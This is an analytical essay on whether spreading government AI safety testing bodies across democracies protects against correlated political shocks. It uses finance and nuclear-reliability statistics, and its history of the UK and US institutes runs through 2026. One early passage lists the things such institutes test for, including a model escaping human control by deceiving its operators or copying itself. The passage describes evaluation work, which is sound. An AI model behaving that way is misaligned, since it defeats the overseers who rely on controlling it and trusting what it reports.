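# Correlated political risk across democracies and the spreading of AI safety institutions between countries

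## What could be lost, and why spreading it might help

AI safety capacity is the people, money, legal powers, model access and published science that a society uses to test and limit dangerous AI systems. Most of it is only a few years old, and most of it is in a handful of democracies, especially the United Kingdom, the United States and the members of the European Union. An election, a change of policy or pressure from an ally can close an organisation that does this work or redirect it to other goals. One response is jurisdictional hedging, which means placing the capacity under several governments so that no single political event removes all of it. How well this works depends largely on whether those countries tend to go through similar political changes at the same time.

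The vocabulary comes from finance. Diversifying means dividing what one owns among holdings that do not all do badly at the same time. Hedging, a narrower term, means holding something because it should keep its value when the main holding loses value. Correlation measures how much two things tend to rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no such tendency) to 1 (always together). Owning shares in two banks gives little protection against a banking crisis, which will hurt both. Similarly, having AI safety institutes in two countries gives little protection against political change if those countries change course together.

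### What a government evaluation body does

A government AI evaluation body is a state-funded organisation that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the first such body the job of testing advanced systems, doing basic research on their safety, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The tests would check whether a system could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it could harm society through manipulation or bias, whether a determined user could break its safeguards, and whether it had abilities that might let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

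The institute's influence comes from what it learns by testing models, because a government with its own testers does not have to rely on developers' claims. Ministers also argued that only a state can run some of these tests, since questions about weapons require secret information. The institute is not a regulator, and it does not certify models as safe or decide whether companies may release them.

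*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, describes the usual testing methods. Testers run automated sets of tasks to measure what a model can do. They also try to provoke harmful output, which is known as red-teaming. They study how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and they watch how it behaves when it acts with some autonomy. In the United States, developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers see what the model can do and not only what it refuses to do. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 press release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US centre, reports this practice. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen. All of this testing depends on agreements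 that the companies entered voluntarily.

The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, to which the government gave £100 million. (Foundation models are large AI systems, trained on massive data sets, that serve many purposes.) The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented it chiefly as a way to build national AI capability and spread the technology through the economy, with safety as one aim among others. In June ministers made the technology investor Ian Hogarth its chair and now put safety research first in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak obtained promises of early model access from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 2 November 2023, as an international summit on AI safety closed at Bletchley Park, he turned the Taskforce into the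 AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that other governments and the companies welcomed the move. The UK government later reported that nine leading developers had agreed around the same time to let governments test their next models before and after release.

The American institute dates from the same week. The US Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that it would sit inside NIST and support an executive order President Biden had signed a few days earlier. Britain promised to continue its institute's annual funding for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money, whereas the American institute depended on an order that the next president could revoke and on money that Congress votes each year. The Centre for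 Future Generations' survey *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) flagged this exposure to elections before the US vote that November.

Other governments quickly followed in different ways. Japan founded a new institute in early 2024, Singapore gave the work to an existing research centre, and France combined two public laboratories. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The European Union gave the role to its AI Office, the only one of these bodies with the power to enforce a law. The international network of these bodies now has ten members, including Kenya, according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

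### Four kinds of capacity

A country could lose more than testing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) separates laws, institutions, funding programmes and voluntary guidance when comparing national policies, because a binding rule and a detailed voluntary framework may address the same problem but create different duties. A similar division is useful here because a country can lose one kind of capacity while keeping another, and each kind can move abroad on different terms.

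Testing needs scarce staff, computing power and the cooperation of developers, so it can move only to the few places that have all three. Binding rules are laws that developers must follow, and the EU's AI Act is the main example. The US Congress has passed no broad law on AI, although California and some other states have enacted measures, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes. A statute cannot move to another country, but it is harder to get rid of than a team of researchers because a legislature has to vote to repeal it.

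Shared science is the public account of what AI systems can do and how they fail. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned from a group led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Published science is very safe from politics because thousands of people already have copies, but the next edition of the report is less safe. Finally, there are nonprofits that study or test AI systems, such as METR in California, and their donors. The nonprofits rely on a small number of funders rather than on government funding, and they need companies to choose to give them access.

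The four kinds are less separate in practice than in theory. Britain placed the secretariat of Bengio's report inside its own institute, so one British government decision could damage both testing and shared science. The number of countries involved is therefore a poor measure of how well a society has spread its capacity.

### What a political shock looks like

A political shock is a change of government, policy or outside pressure that closes, redirects, starves or silences safety capacity.

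Closure is the easiest kind of loss to recognise. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that, within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Trump repealed Biden's order, which had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. The institute continued to exist after the repeal.

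Redirection changes an organisation's job without closing it. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute in June 2025, he also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This was a partial redirection at most, because FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role more or less unchanged.

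A safety institute's funding can fall behind its workload even if its budget isn't cut. The US centre received $10 million for 2024–25, and in November 2026 its allocation was still $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Over the same period, developers released many more models for it to examine, and these were much more capable.

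Loss of independence or voice is the hardest form of loss to see from outside. In June 2026 administration officials told the US centre to stop publishing its model assessments, although its staff went on testing for the government's own use (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Two former officials have since told the Associated Press that the White House wants the centre to report informally to one of its offices. For a researcher in Canada or Japan who relied on the published results, the effect is much the same as if the centre had closed, even though the organisation chart is unchanged.

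Some governments and analysts think lighter rules are better policy, so this list should not be read as a list of errors. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) quotes the Republican Party's 2024 platform, which promised to repeal an order that it said "hinders AI innovation". The investor David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment no matter who oversees it. Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of AI policy in October 2026, rejects a pause in development because other countries would carry on. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the centre's move towards the White House necessary, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some observers expect the move to bring the centre more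 prominence and perhaps more money.

So "failure" below means only a loss of capacity. A country that decides to test less has lost capacity even if it gets the growth it hoped for. A government that opposes regulation can still keep its capacity by paying for excellent testing.

### The case for spreading, and two doubts about it

The argument for jurisdictional hedging starts from the fact that countries can use each other's findings. Much the same frontier models are on sale in most democracies, so a test result that a British team publishes is nearly as useful in Ottawa as in London. Losing one of several competent public testers would therefore be a setback, but losing the last would be far worse, because governments would have to rely on what developers choose to tell them.

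Spreading capacity across more countries lowers the chance of losing all of it at once. It does not make any particular shock less likely, and having more institutes will mean more shocks in total. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two institutes has a one in five chance of being lost over a decade. The chance of losing both is one in twenty-five if their fates are independent, but still one in five if they always fail together.

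A president can revoke an order in an afternoon, but building a team takes much longer, so in an emergency an institute that already exists abroad is worth much more than the money to found one. The British Taskforce needed about four months to assemble its first evaluators, even with the prime minister's support and £100 million. The EU's AI Office had a law and a budget, but the Centre for Future Generations found that its AI safety unit still had no head more than 104 days after the office launched.

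A recent case fits the argument closely. In October 2026, while the US centre was silent, British ministers announced a further £120 million for UK AISI, citing cyber and biological threats (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The institute had already survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. If the allies had left government testing to Washington in 2023, there would have been no British institute to expand. But this is one pair of countries at one moment, and it would be rash to infer a rule from it.

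One worry is that the political shocks are correlated across countries. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) documents a turn that many countries made within a few months. The G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and both took "safety" out of their institutes' names. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act. Kraus attributes much of this turn, but not all of it, to the Trump administration. France had joined Germany and Italy against EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when Biden was still president, partly out of concern for the French start-up Mistral. If that is right, American influence and a shared appetite for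 growth separately push democracies the same way, and moving an institute from one ally to another is a weak defence against either.

It is unclear how much this should worry advocates of hedging, because most of what Kraus collects concerns statements, names and summit agendas. He also records that several institutes kept testing together, American states kept passing laws, and work on the international science report continued. Britain's extra money came a year later. Whether hedging works depends on whether democracies lose capacity at the same time, and they can evidently change their tone together without doing so.

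The other doubt is about size. The new institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, by the estimate in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), against roughly £66 million a year for UK AISI, the figure in Mint's *AI oversight*. Pay shows what this means for recruitment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares base salaries for technical staff:

| Employer | Base salary, technical roles |
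|---|---|
| EU AI Office (senior roles) | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |

UK AISI also has priority access to national supercomputers, whereas the AI Office's plans for obtaining computing power remain unclear. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, so a weaker institute may never receive an unreleased model. Such an institute could survive every election but be of little use as a backup when a larger one fails, a problem financiers call basis risk.

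An institute can do substantial work on a small budget, as the US centre did when it carried out its 40-odd evaluations on $10 million a year. But the centre had American developers close at hand and classified facilities to work in, and a new institute in a small country would probably have neither. Sharing the work among more countries also doesn't increase the total funding, so each additional institute that draws on it leaves less for the others. Anyone who proposes to spread capacity has to weigh the protection it provides, which correlated political risk may already have reduced, against the tests that institutes could no longer run.

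## How correlation limits diversification

Economists studying investors in the 1950s worked out how much correlation reduces the protection that diversification gives. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, argued that holding many securities does not make the total return almost certain, because the returns are "too intercorrelated". This contradicted the common view that, by the law of large numbers, chance gains and losses would cancel out across enough securities. The same objection applies to AI safety institutes, although advocates of jurisdictional hedging worry about every institute failing together rather than about how widely returns vary.

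### The floor under a diversified portfolio

Markowitz measured risk by variance, the average squared distance between a return and its expected value. Suppose an investor splits money equally among n holdings, each with variance s², and each pair has correlation r. The variance of the whole portfolio is then

s² [ r + (1 − r)/n ]

Each holding has a weight of 1/n, so the portfolio's variance is the sum of n terms of s²/n², one for each holding, and n(n − 1) terms of r·s²/n², one for each ordered pair of different holdings. Adding these up gives the formula. As n grows, the part that depends on n shrinks towards zero and the other part stays constant, so for a positive r the variance never falls below r·s². Markowitz (1976) called this limit the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited*.

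It helps to restate the result as an effective number of holdings, meaning the number of fully independent holdings that would have the same variance:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of holdings stays below 1/r however large n becomes. With r = 0.39, four holdings are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, ten to 2.2, and a thousand to fewer than 2.6. An investor with four such holdings would diversify more by replacing them with four that have a correlation of 0.1, for an effective number of 3.1, than by adding hundreds more with a correlation of 0.39.

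The formula also assumes that the holdings are equal in size, but AI safety institutes are not. When holdings are independent but unequal, the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. UK AISI's budget is about nine times that of the average new institute. If budgets are a fair measure of capacity, UK AISI and four average institutes would count as only about two equal ones, even if their political risks were independent.

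### From returns to failures

A share price moves up and down by degrees, but the simplest way to think about an institute is that it either fails during some period or doesn't. Let p be the probability that it fails, and score each institute 1 if it fails and 0 if it survives. The variance of that score is p(1 − p). The covariance of two such scores is the probability that both institutes fail minus p², and the correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

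P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each institute fails with probability p = 0.2, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that both fail is 0.04 when they are independent and rises by 0.016 for each extra 0.1 of correlation. Equivalently, once one institute has failed, the chance that the other fails too is p + r(1 − p), where r is the correlation.

A negative r would make the second institute a hedge in the strict sense. This could happen if a retreat in one country alarmed voters or ministers in another. With p = 0.2, however, r cannot go below −0.25, rather than the usual minimum of −1, because at −0.25 the probability that both institutes fail is already zero.

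Correlation summarizes how the institutes' failures are related, but it doesn't identify the cause. One possible cause is a common shock, such as an international turn against regulation. Suppose this shock has a probability of 0.2 during a decade. If it occurs, each institute fails with probability 0.7. If it doesn't, each fails with probability 0.075 for local reasons such as a budget dispute. Once we know whether the shock has occurred, one institute's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

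The overall chance that one institute fails is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.2, as before. The chance that two institutes both fail is 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.1025. Putting this into the formula for joint failure gives r = (0.1025 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.39. Adding a second institute therefore roughly halves the risk that every institute fails, whereas adding an independent one would cut it by four-fifths.

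The table shows the probability that every institute fails. The last column assumes a harsher case, in which a shock with probability 0.15 closes every institute. To keep p at 0.2, each institute also has a chance of about 0.059 of failing if the shock doesn't occur.

| Number of institutes | Independent | Shock that closes each with probability 0.7 | Shock that closes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
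| 2 | 0.04 | 0.1025 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.069 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.048 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.006 | 0.150 |

With four institutes, the risk of losing all of them under the milder shock is 30 times what it would be if their failures were independent. Each new institute multiplies the risk by roughly 0.7 rather than 0.2, because each failure makes it more likely that the shock has occurred. The probability of the shock is 0.2 at first, 0.7 after one institute fails, and 0.96 after two. By then the remaining institutes are almost certainly facing the shock too, so each one's chance of failing is close to 0.7.

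With four institutes and p = 0.2, the average number of failures is 0.8 whether or not they are correlated, but correlation makes failures more likely to occur together. Compared with independent failures, the milder shock raises the chance that all four institutes survive from 0.41 to 0.59, but it also raises the chance of losing at least three from 0.03 to 0.13. Markowitz pointed out that an investor who cares only about expected return never has a reason to prefer a diversified portfolio. Similarly, a government that cared only about the average number of working institutes, and not about the risk of losing them all, would have no reason to spread them across countries.

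Diversification reduces the risk only slightly because it can't protect against the shock that closes every institute. Additional institutes protect only against local failures, which are a small part of the risk. A second institute lowers the risk from 0.2 to 0.153, and the next eight together lower it by only about 0.003 more.

Measuring r, which is 0.71 in the harsher world, is not enough to tell such worlds apart. Suppose that a shock with probability 0.089 closes every institute and that each institute otherwise fails with probability 0.122. Then p is still 0.2, r is still 0.39, and two institutes still fail together with probability 0.1025. But four institutes all fail with probability 0.089, nearly twice the 0.048 in the table. For ten institutes the probability is still 0.089, more than 15 times the table's 0.006. An analyst who knew the exact failure rate and pairwise correlation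 could therefore be badly wrong about the value of a third or a tenth institute.

### Tail dependence

What matters, then, is whether the countries' worst outcomes coincide, and statisticians have a separate measure for this. Let X₁ and X₂ stand for political support for AI safety work in two countries, and let u be a small fraction such as 0.01. Take the cases in which support in the first country is in its own worst 1%, and see how often support in the second country is in its worst 1% as well. The lower tail dependence coefficient, λ, is the value that this proportion approaches as u shrinks to zero:

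λ = lim (u → 0) P( X₂ ≤ F₂⁻¹(u) | X₁ ≤ F₁⁻¹(u) )

Here F⁻¹(u) is the level of support that a country falls to or below with probability u. *Tail dependence for copulas* (2018) gives an equivalent definition, λ = lim C(u,u)/u, where C is a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from how each behaves alone. C(u,v) is the probability that the first variable is in the worst fraction u of its outcomes while the second is in its worst fraction v. C(u,u) is u² for independent countries, so λ is 0, and u for countries that always move together, so λ is 1.

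The Gaussian copula is the pattern of dependence in a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. It has no tail dependence when r is below 1. With r = 0.5, if one country is in its worst fifth of outcomes, the other is in its worst fifth about 44% of the time. For the worst twentieth the proportion is 24%, for the worst hundredth 13%, and for the worst thousandth only 5%. Someone who used this copula would conclude that the most extreme political shocks rarely strike two countries together, even when their ordinary politics are fairly closely linked.

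The t copula leads to a different conclusion. One can build it by drawing two correlated normal variables and multiplying both by the same random factor, and Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, start from a construction of this type. Usually the factor is unremarkable. Occasionally it is very large, and then both variables tend to become extreme at the same time. A number called the degrees of freedom, written ν, controls how much the factor varies and so, as *Copulas* explains, how much tail dependence there is. Fewer degrees of freedom mean more of it:

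λ = 2·T( −√[(ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r)] )

where T is the cumulative distribution function of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and r = 0.5, the quantity in brackets is −1.29 and λ is about 0.25. Even with r = 0 it would be about 0.08, because the shared factor is still there.

The two copulas with r = 0.5 differ by only about three percentage points for outcomes in the worst fifth, but for the worst thousandth, one gives 5% and the other more than 25%. Ordinary political ups and downs therefore can't show which copula is more accurate, and the extreme events that could are rare.

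### What happened in stock markets

Financial markets have enough data for a proper test. In *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, Longin and Solnik (2000) used 456 months of stock returns, ending in December 1996, from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They paired the American market with each of the others and estimated the correlation between returns beyond a given threshold, separately for large losses and large gains.

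Over all months, the correlation between the American and British markets was 0.52. It was 0.68 for losses worse than 10% and 0.19 for gains above 10%. The result did not depend on the crash of October 1987 alone, since British shares had 19 months with returns below −10%. When Longin and Solnik chose the thresholds statistically, the average correlation across the four pairs of markets was 0.505 for large losses and 0.124 for large gains. The difference was statistically significant for Britain, France and Germany but not for Japan.

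For normal variables, correlation falls towards zero as the values become more extreme. Longin and Solnik calculated that if two normal variables have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between values beyond one standard deviation is 0.48, and beyond four standard deviations it is 0.14. The large gains fitted this pattern, but the large losses did not. Foreign shares therefore gave investors the least protection in months of large losses, when they needed it most.

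Democracies may also move together in a crisis, even if their ordinary elections look unrelated, but share prices are weak evidence for this. The same few investors can sell in London and New York on the same morning, whereas Britain and France have separate electorates.

Longin and Solnik also describe how a constant correlation can appear to rise in turbulent periods, which is easy to misread as a real change when looking at political evidence. Suppose the true correlation between the American market and another is always 0.5. If the months are split in half by the size of the American movement in either direction, the measured correlation will be 0.21 in the calm half and 0.62 in the turbulent half. Likewise, a burst of similar decisions in a turbulent year such as 2025 would not by itself show that countries had become more closely tied. An analyst would have to compare it with what a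 constant correlation would produce in a year with such large movements.

### When spreading adds to the danger

Diversification can be harmful as well as less useful than it looks. *Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) models financial firms that share risks with one another. Each firm may be right to diversify as far as it can, yet the result may be worse for society, because the firms end up exposed to the same risks and can collapse together. Whether this happens depends heavily on the statistical distribution of the risks. When it does, the best outcome for society involves less risk sharing and a lower chance of mass collapse.

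Tabner (2015), in *Diversification and Systemic Risk (Digest Summary)*, describes how investors' own behaviour can create covariance that was not there before. Investors who diversify tend to hold the same assets, so when some of them have to sell, prices fall for the others too. The digest compares them to mountain climbers on one rope, which can both stop a fall and spread it. The remedy it reports is to reduce the overlap between investors' portfolios.

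Institutes can also make their own risks more correlated. If five of them use the same tests, hire from the same pool of researchers and depend on the same companies for early access to models, a flaw in the tests or a decision by those companies affects all five. Common methods are useful because they let one government check another's results. But an international network could raise the correlation r even as it improved every member's work, and a count of institutes would not show that increase.

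Whether diversification reduces risk also depends on how risk is measured. Financial regulators often use value at risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a small chance, such as 5%, of exceeding. If a single institute holds all of a country group's capacity and has a 4% chance of failing, the value at risk at the 5% level is zero. If the capacity is split equally between two independent institutes, each with the same 4% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least half of it is 7.8%. Value at risk therefore rises from zero to half the capacity, even though the chance of losing everything falls from 4% to 0.16%.

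Ibragimov and Walden's *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* discusses a more serious version of this result, in which diversification can raise value at risk when losses are extremely heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses dominate the total. The paper extends this to losses with an upper limit, provided that the limit is high enough. *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification* explains that, measured by value at risk, risks with tail dependence do not always benefit less from diversification than risks without it.

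None of this is a strong argument against jurisdictional hedging if the aim is to avoid losing every competent tester. But spreading work across institutes makes failure more likely if the work needs all of them, as in a joint test where each contributes a part that the others cannot supply. In the common-shock example, the chance that at least one institute fails rises from 0.2 with one institute to 0.30 with two and 0.41 with four.

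### Common causes in nuclear plants

A nuclear power plant has several emergency pumps and generators so that one can take over when another breaks. But a single flood or bad maintenance procedure can disable all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for this. Let Q be the total probability that one component fails. A fraction β of that probability comes from causes that disable every component in the group, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component only. For n components and small probabilities,

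P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

Adding components shrinks the second term quickly but does not change the first. The shock that closes every institute fits this model with Q = 0.2 and β = 0.75, so the floor, βQ, is 0.15. To lower the floor, an engineer has to make the components less alike, for instance by installing a steam-driven pump next to an electric one. The political equivalent would be to choose countries whose governments face different pressures.

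The beta-factor model assumes that every common cause disables the whole group, which is often too pessimistic. American analysts mostly use more detailed models, including one that estimates the share of failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to the whole group. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work on these shares for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one set of estimates, for pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, both pumps are out in about 1.1% of failure events. The figure for the two institutes in the common-shock example is 34%. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the institutes' failure probability of 0.2 is high enough that coincidence alone would produce 11%.

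The share also depends on the cause. It is 3.5% for pump failures with environmental causes, which include fire, vibration and debris, 1.9% for those caused by human error, and 1.5% for those caused by design faults. A single value of r for "political risk" may hide similar differences. A quarrel over one ministry's budget probably has little effect abroad, while pressure from an ally that several governments depend on could affect all of them.

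Ma and colleagues also raise the question of whether data on common-cause failures within a single reactor unit can be applied to equipment in different units at one site. Some risk models already apply parameters from their database this way. Critics worry that this overstates the risk, since the links between units are probably weaker in most cases. Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the database, plans a limited study to find out. Institutes in two countries may likewise have weaker links than two agencies under one government, but this would need to be measured.

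Even this industry is running short of evidence. American plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Events in which a whole group failed fell from 25 to 2. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become increasingly difficult and may need a new method.

### Where politics differs from markets and machines

Researchers have far less data for applying these formulas to AI safety institutes than Longin and Solnik had for stock markets. The oldest institute dates from 2023, and the international network has ten members. Longin and Solnik had 456 months of prices, but only 16 to 25 per country were bad enough to count as the lower tail, and their estimate of the correlation between large American and British losses had a standard error of 0.12. Moving the correlation that far above or below 0.39 would put the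 chance of losing two institutes between 0.08 and 0.12, and the real uncertainty about politics must be much larger. Researchers can use elections and other policies as substitutes, but a change of government isn't the same as the loss of an institute.

With so few countries, their individual features also matter more than any average. The formulas treat all pairs as interchangeable, but the link between Washington and London may be quite unlike the link between Paris and Tokyo, and one badly chosen partner out of three makes a large difference. Markowitz thought that investors' estimates should combine "statistical techniques and the judgment of practical men" rather than rely on past data alone. Estimates for institutes will have to rely mostly on judgment.

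Investors can also take a falling share price as a warning and sell the same day. Institutes have no share price, so outsiders have to guess at their health from budgets, departures and publications. Even classifying an institute as "failed" or "survived" is hard, because the US centre, for example, went on testing for the government after it stopped publishing. A government that sees trouble coming cannot exchange its institute for a healthy one.

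The examples count two institutes as failing together if both fail at any point in the decade, even if one recovers before the other fails. Suppose that each failure lasts two years and that the starting dates are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the first eight years. Two failures would then overlap in about 44% of cases. A common shock tends to bring the dates closer together, which makes overlap more likely. The calculation should therefore include how quickly a country can rebuild, along with p and r.

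Perhaps the largest difference is that people's decisions can change the probabilities. A minister who knows that an ally tests the same models has an argument for cutting the institute at home, whereas adding a second pump does not make the first less reliable. If having a second institute raised each one's chance of failing from 0.2 to 0.3, and the correlation r stayed at 0.39, the probability that both would fail would be 0.17, only slightly below the original 0.2 for a single institute.

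Governments may also respond in the opposite direction, by protecting their own institute after another country loses one. In the common-shock example, if one institute fails, the other has a 51% chance of failing too. If ministers in the second country lowered this chance to 30%, the risk of losing both would fall from 0.1025 to 0.06. Britain's extra money for UK AISI in October 2026 would fit that pattern, although ministers gave other reasons for it.

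## Do democracies' elections move together?

The formulas for joint failure need a value for r, and AI safety institutes are too new for us to estimate it from their history. Elections are the best substitute, because democracies have held them for generations and a change of government is one of the main ways an institute loses support. Votes in different democracies seem to move together, at least in Europe, but only weakly.

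### What the studies measured

Political scientists were slow to find a link between elections in different democracies. Viggo Høst and Martin Paldam looked for an international element in the votes of 17 rich countries between 1948 and 1985. *The Economic Roots of Cross-National Similarity in Voter Preferences* (Fortunato, Williams and Juhl, 2024) lists Høst and Paldam's 1990 article among the early work that doubted there was one. Later researchers found more evidence of a link. HeeMin Kim and Richard Fording estimated the position of the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right, at each national election. They found that the median voter moved left across Western democracies in the 1960s and right in the 1980s.

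In *Partisan Waves*, Kayser (2009) studied voting intentions in eight European countries using Eurobarometer, a regular survey that asks people across the European Union the same questions. Support for what Kayser calls "luxury parties", which voters associate with higher spending and taxes, rose and fell across countries together with the business cycle. An earlier version of the article, covering 1976 to 1997, estimated that when support for the left among a country's neighbours changed by ten percentage points, support at home changed by 4.3 points in the long run.

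It would be easy to read this as a correlation of 0.43, but the correlation between any two countries was probably lower. The average of several neighbours moves less than any one of them, because their local ups and downs partly cancel out, so a ten-point change in the average is a strong sign that something has affected them all. Suppose that the home country and its k neighbours all vary by the same amount, and that every pair has correlation r. For each point of change in the neighbours' average, the expected change at home is then

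b = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With b = 0.43, r is about 0.10 if all seven other countries count as neighbours, 0.20 if three do, and 0.43 if only one does. This conversion is rough because Kayser's figure is a long-run effect from a model with delays, not a simple slope.

Fortunato and colleagues studied how similar voters' views are across countries, which is a separate question from whether their elections move together. They used 179 Eurobarometer surveys from 30 European democracies between 1976 and 2022, in which people placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). For each pair of countries, they calculated how far respondents would have to move along the scale to make the two distributions identical. This method detects differences that an average would hide. Between 2004 and 2007, the average position hardly changed in either Germany or Portugal, but Germans bunched towards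 the centre while the Portuguese spread out slightly, and the pair's similarity score fell from 1.58 to 1.27.

Across all pairs of countries, similarity rose over the period. Joint EU membership was associated with a similarity score 0.032 higher, and joint use of the euro with a further 0.044. Together, these equal nearly half of the standard deviation within pairs, which is about 0.17. A typical increase in economic similarity or in trade between the two countries was associated with a rise of less than 0.01, only 3% to 5% of that standard deviation. Fortunato and colleagues call these economic effects large because they compare them with the variance, which is in squared units.

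These results provide little direct evidence about r. Two electorates can hold similar views and still change their minds at different times. The statistical model also removes any shift shared by all the countries in the same year, which is the kind that would threaten several institutes at once. Positions on the scale also do not correspond closely to votes. The average respondent moved slightly to the left between 1980 and 2020, from 5.53 to 5.34. Yet nearly one in four European voters now backs a far-right party, almost five times the share in the mid-1990s, according to The Irish Times.

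### Three reasons for votes to move together

Shared economic shocks are the best-supported reason why democracies' elections might move together. Countries that trade heavily with one another tend to go into recession together, and their voters then react to similar conditions. Kayser found that unemployment, including the part that comes from abroad, strongly predicted changes in voting intention. In *How The Left Prospers From Prosperity*, Markussen found that faster growth moves opinion to the left in rich OECD countries, which he explains mainly by demand for social insurance. He also found that the relationship changed over the years he studied, so an estimate from the 1980s may not hold today.

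If shared economic shocks were the only link between democracies' elections, a government looking for a partner would want one whose economy faces different shocks. Fortunato and colleagues studied countries' exposure to the surge of Chinese imports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Joint EU membership and similar industries made two countries' exposure more alike. More trade between them made it less alike, perhaps because close trading partners specialise and so need different goods from the rest of the world.

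Parties may also imitate what won elections abroad. A party is never sure what its own voters want, and the success of a similar party in a neighbouring country is a clue. News coverage could help such ideas spread. Damião, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right*, collected about 21,500 news items from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal in the two months before the 2024 European Parliament elections. The radical right received more attention than would be expected from its election results or poll ratings, especially in Austria, Germany and Ireland. In Ireland, where it had no seats in parliament, it was mentioned more than any other part of the political spectrum, partly because the count included foreign parties and leaders. The study counted mentions and did not test whether they changed any votes.

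Fortunato and colleagues doubt that parties need to imitate each other to arrive at the same policies. If electorates are becoming more alike, parties in different countries may do so independently. Imitation would spread a policy outwards from wherever it first succeeded, so an institute's supporters abroad would have some warning, but independent responses to the same conditions could come at any time.

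Finally, voters in many countries may turn against whoever is in power, as they did in 2024. Britain's Conservatives lost office after 14 years, the Democrats lost the White House, and the ruling parties of India, Japan and South Africa lost their parliamentary majorities. The usual explanation is the rise in prices after the pandemic. There were exceptions, such as Mexico, where the ruling party easily kept the presidency.

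Anger at incumbents makes governments change at around the same time, but not necessarily in the same political direction. Britain moved to the left in July 2024 and the United States to the right in November. A change of government endangers an AI safety institute only if the incoming party dislikes the institute's work or wants to undo what the previous government did. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but Labour kept the institute the Conservatives had set up. Changes of government could therefore be highly correlated across democracies while losses of institutes' capacity are only weakly correlated.

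### Backlash against Trump

Political events in one country can also push voters elsewhere in the opposite direction. In January 2025 Canada's Conservatives led the governing Liberals by more than 20 points in some polls. Trump then threatened heavy tariffs and talked of making Canada the 51st American state, and in April the Liberals won under a new leader, Mark Carney. Five days later Australia's Labor government, which had trailed in several polls at the start of the year, won 94 of the 150 seats in the lower house. The conservative leaders in both countries lost their own seats.

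Observers disagree about how much of this was due to Trump. The timing in Canada fits a Trump effect well, but the Liberals had also replaced Justin Trudeau, an unpopular prime minister, and Carney had scrapped a consumer carbon tax that many voters disliked. The Conservatives' share of the vote rose from about 34% in 2021 to 41%, and the Liberals stayed in office largely because supporters of the left-wing New Democrats switched to them. Judged only by the Conservative vote, Canada would seem to have moved to the right along with the United States.

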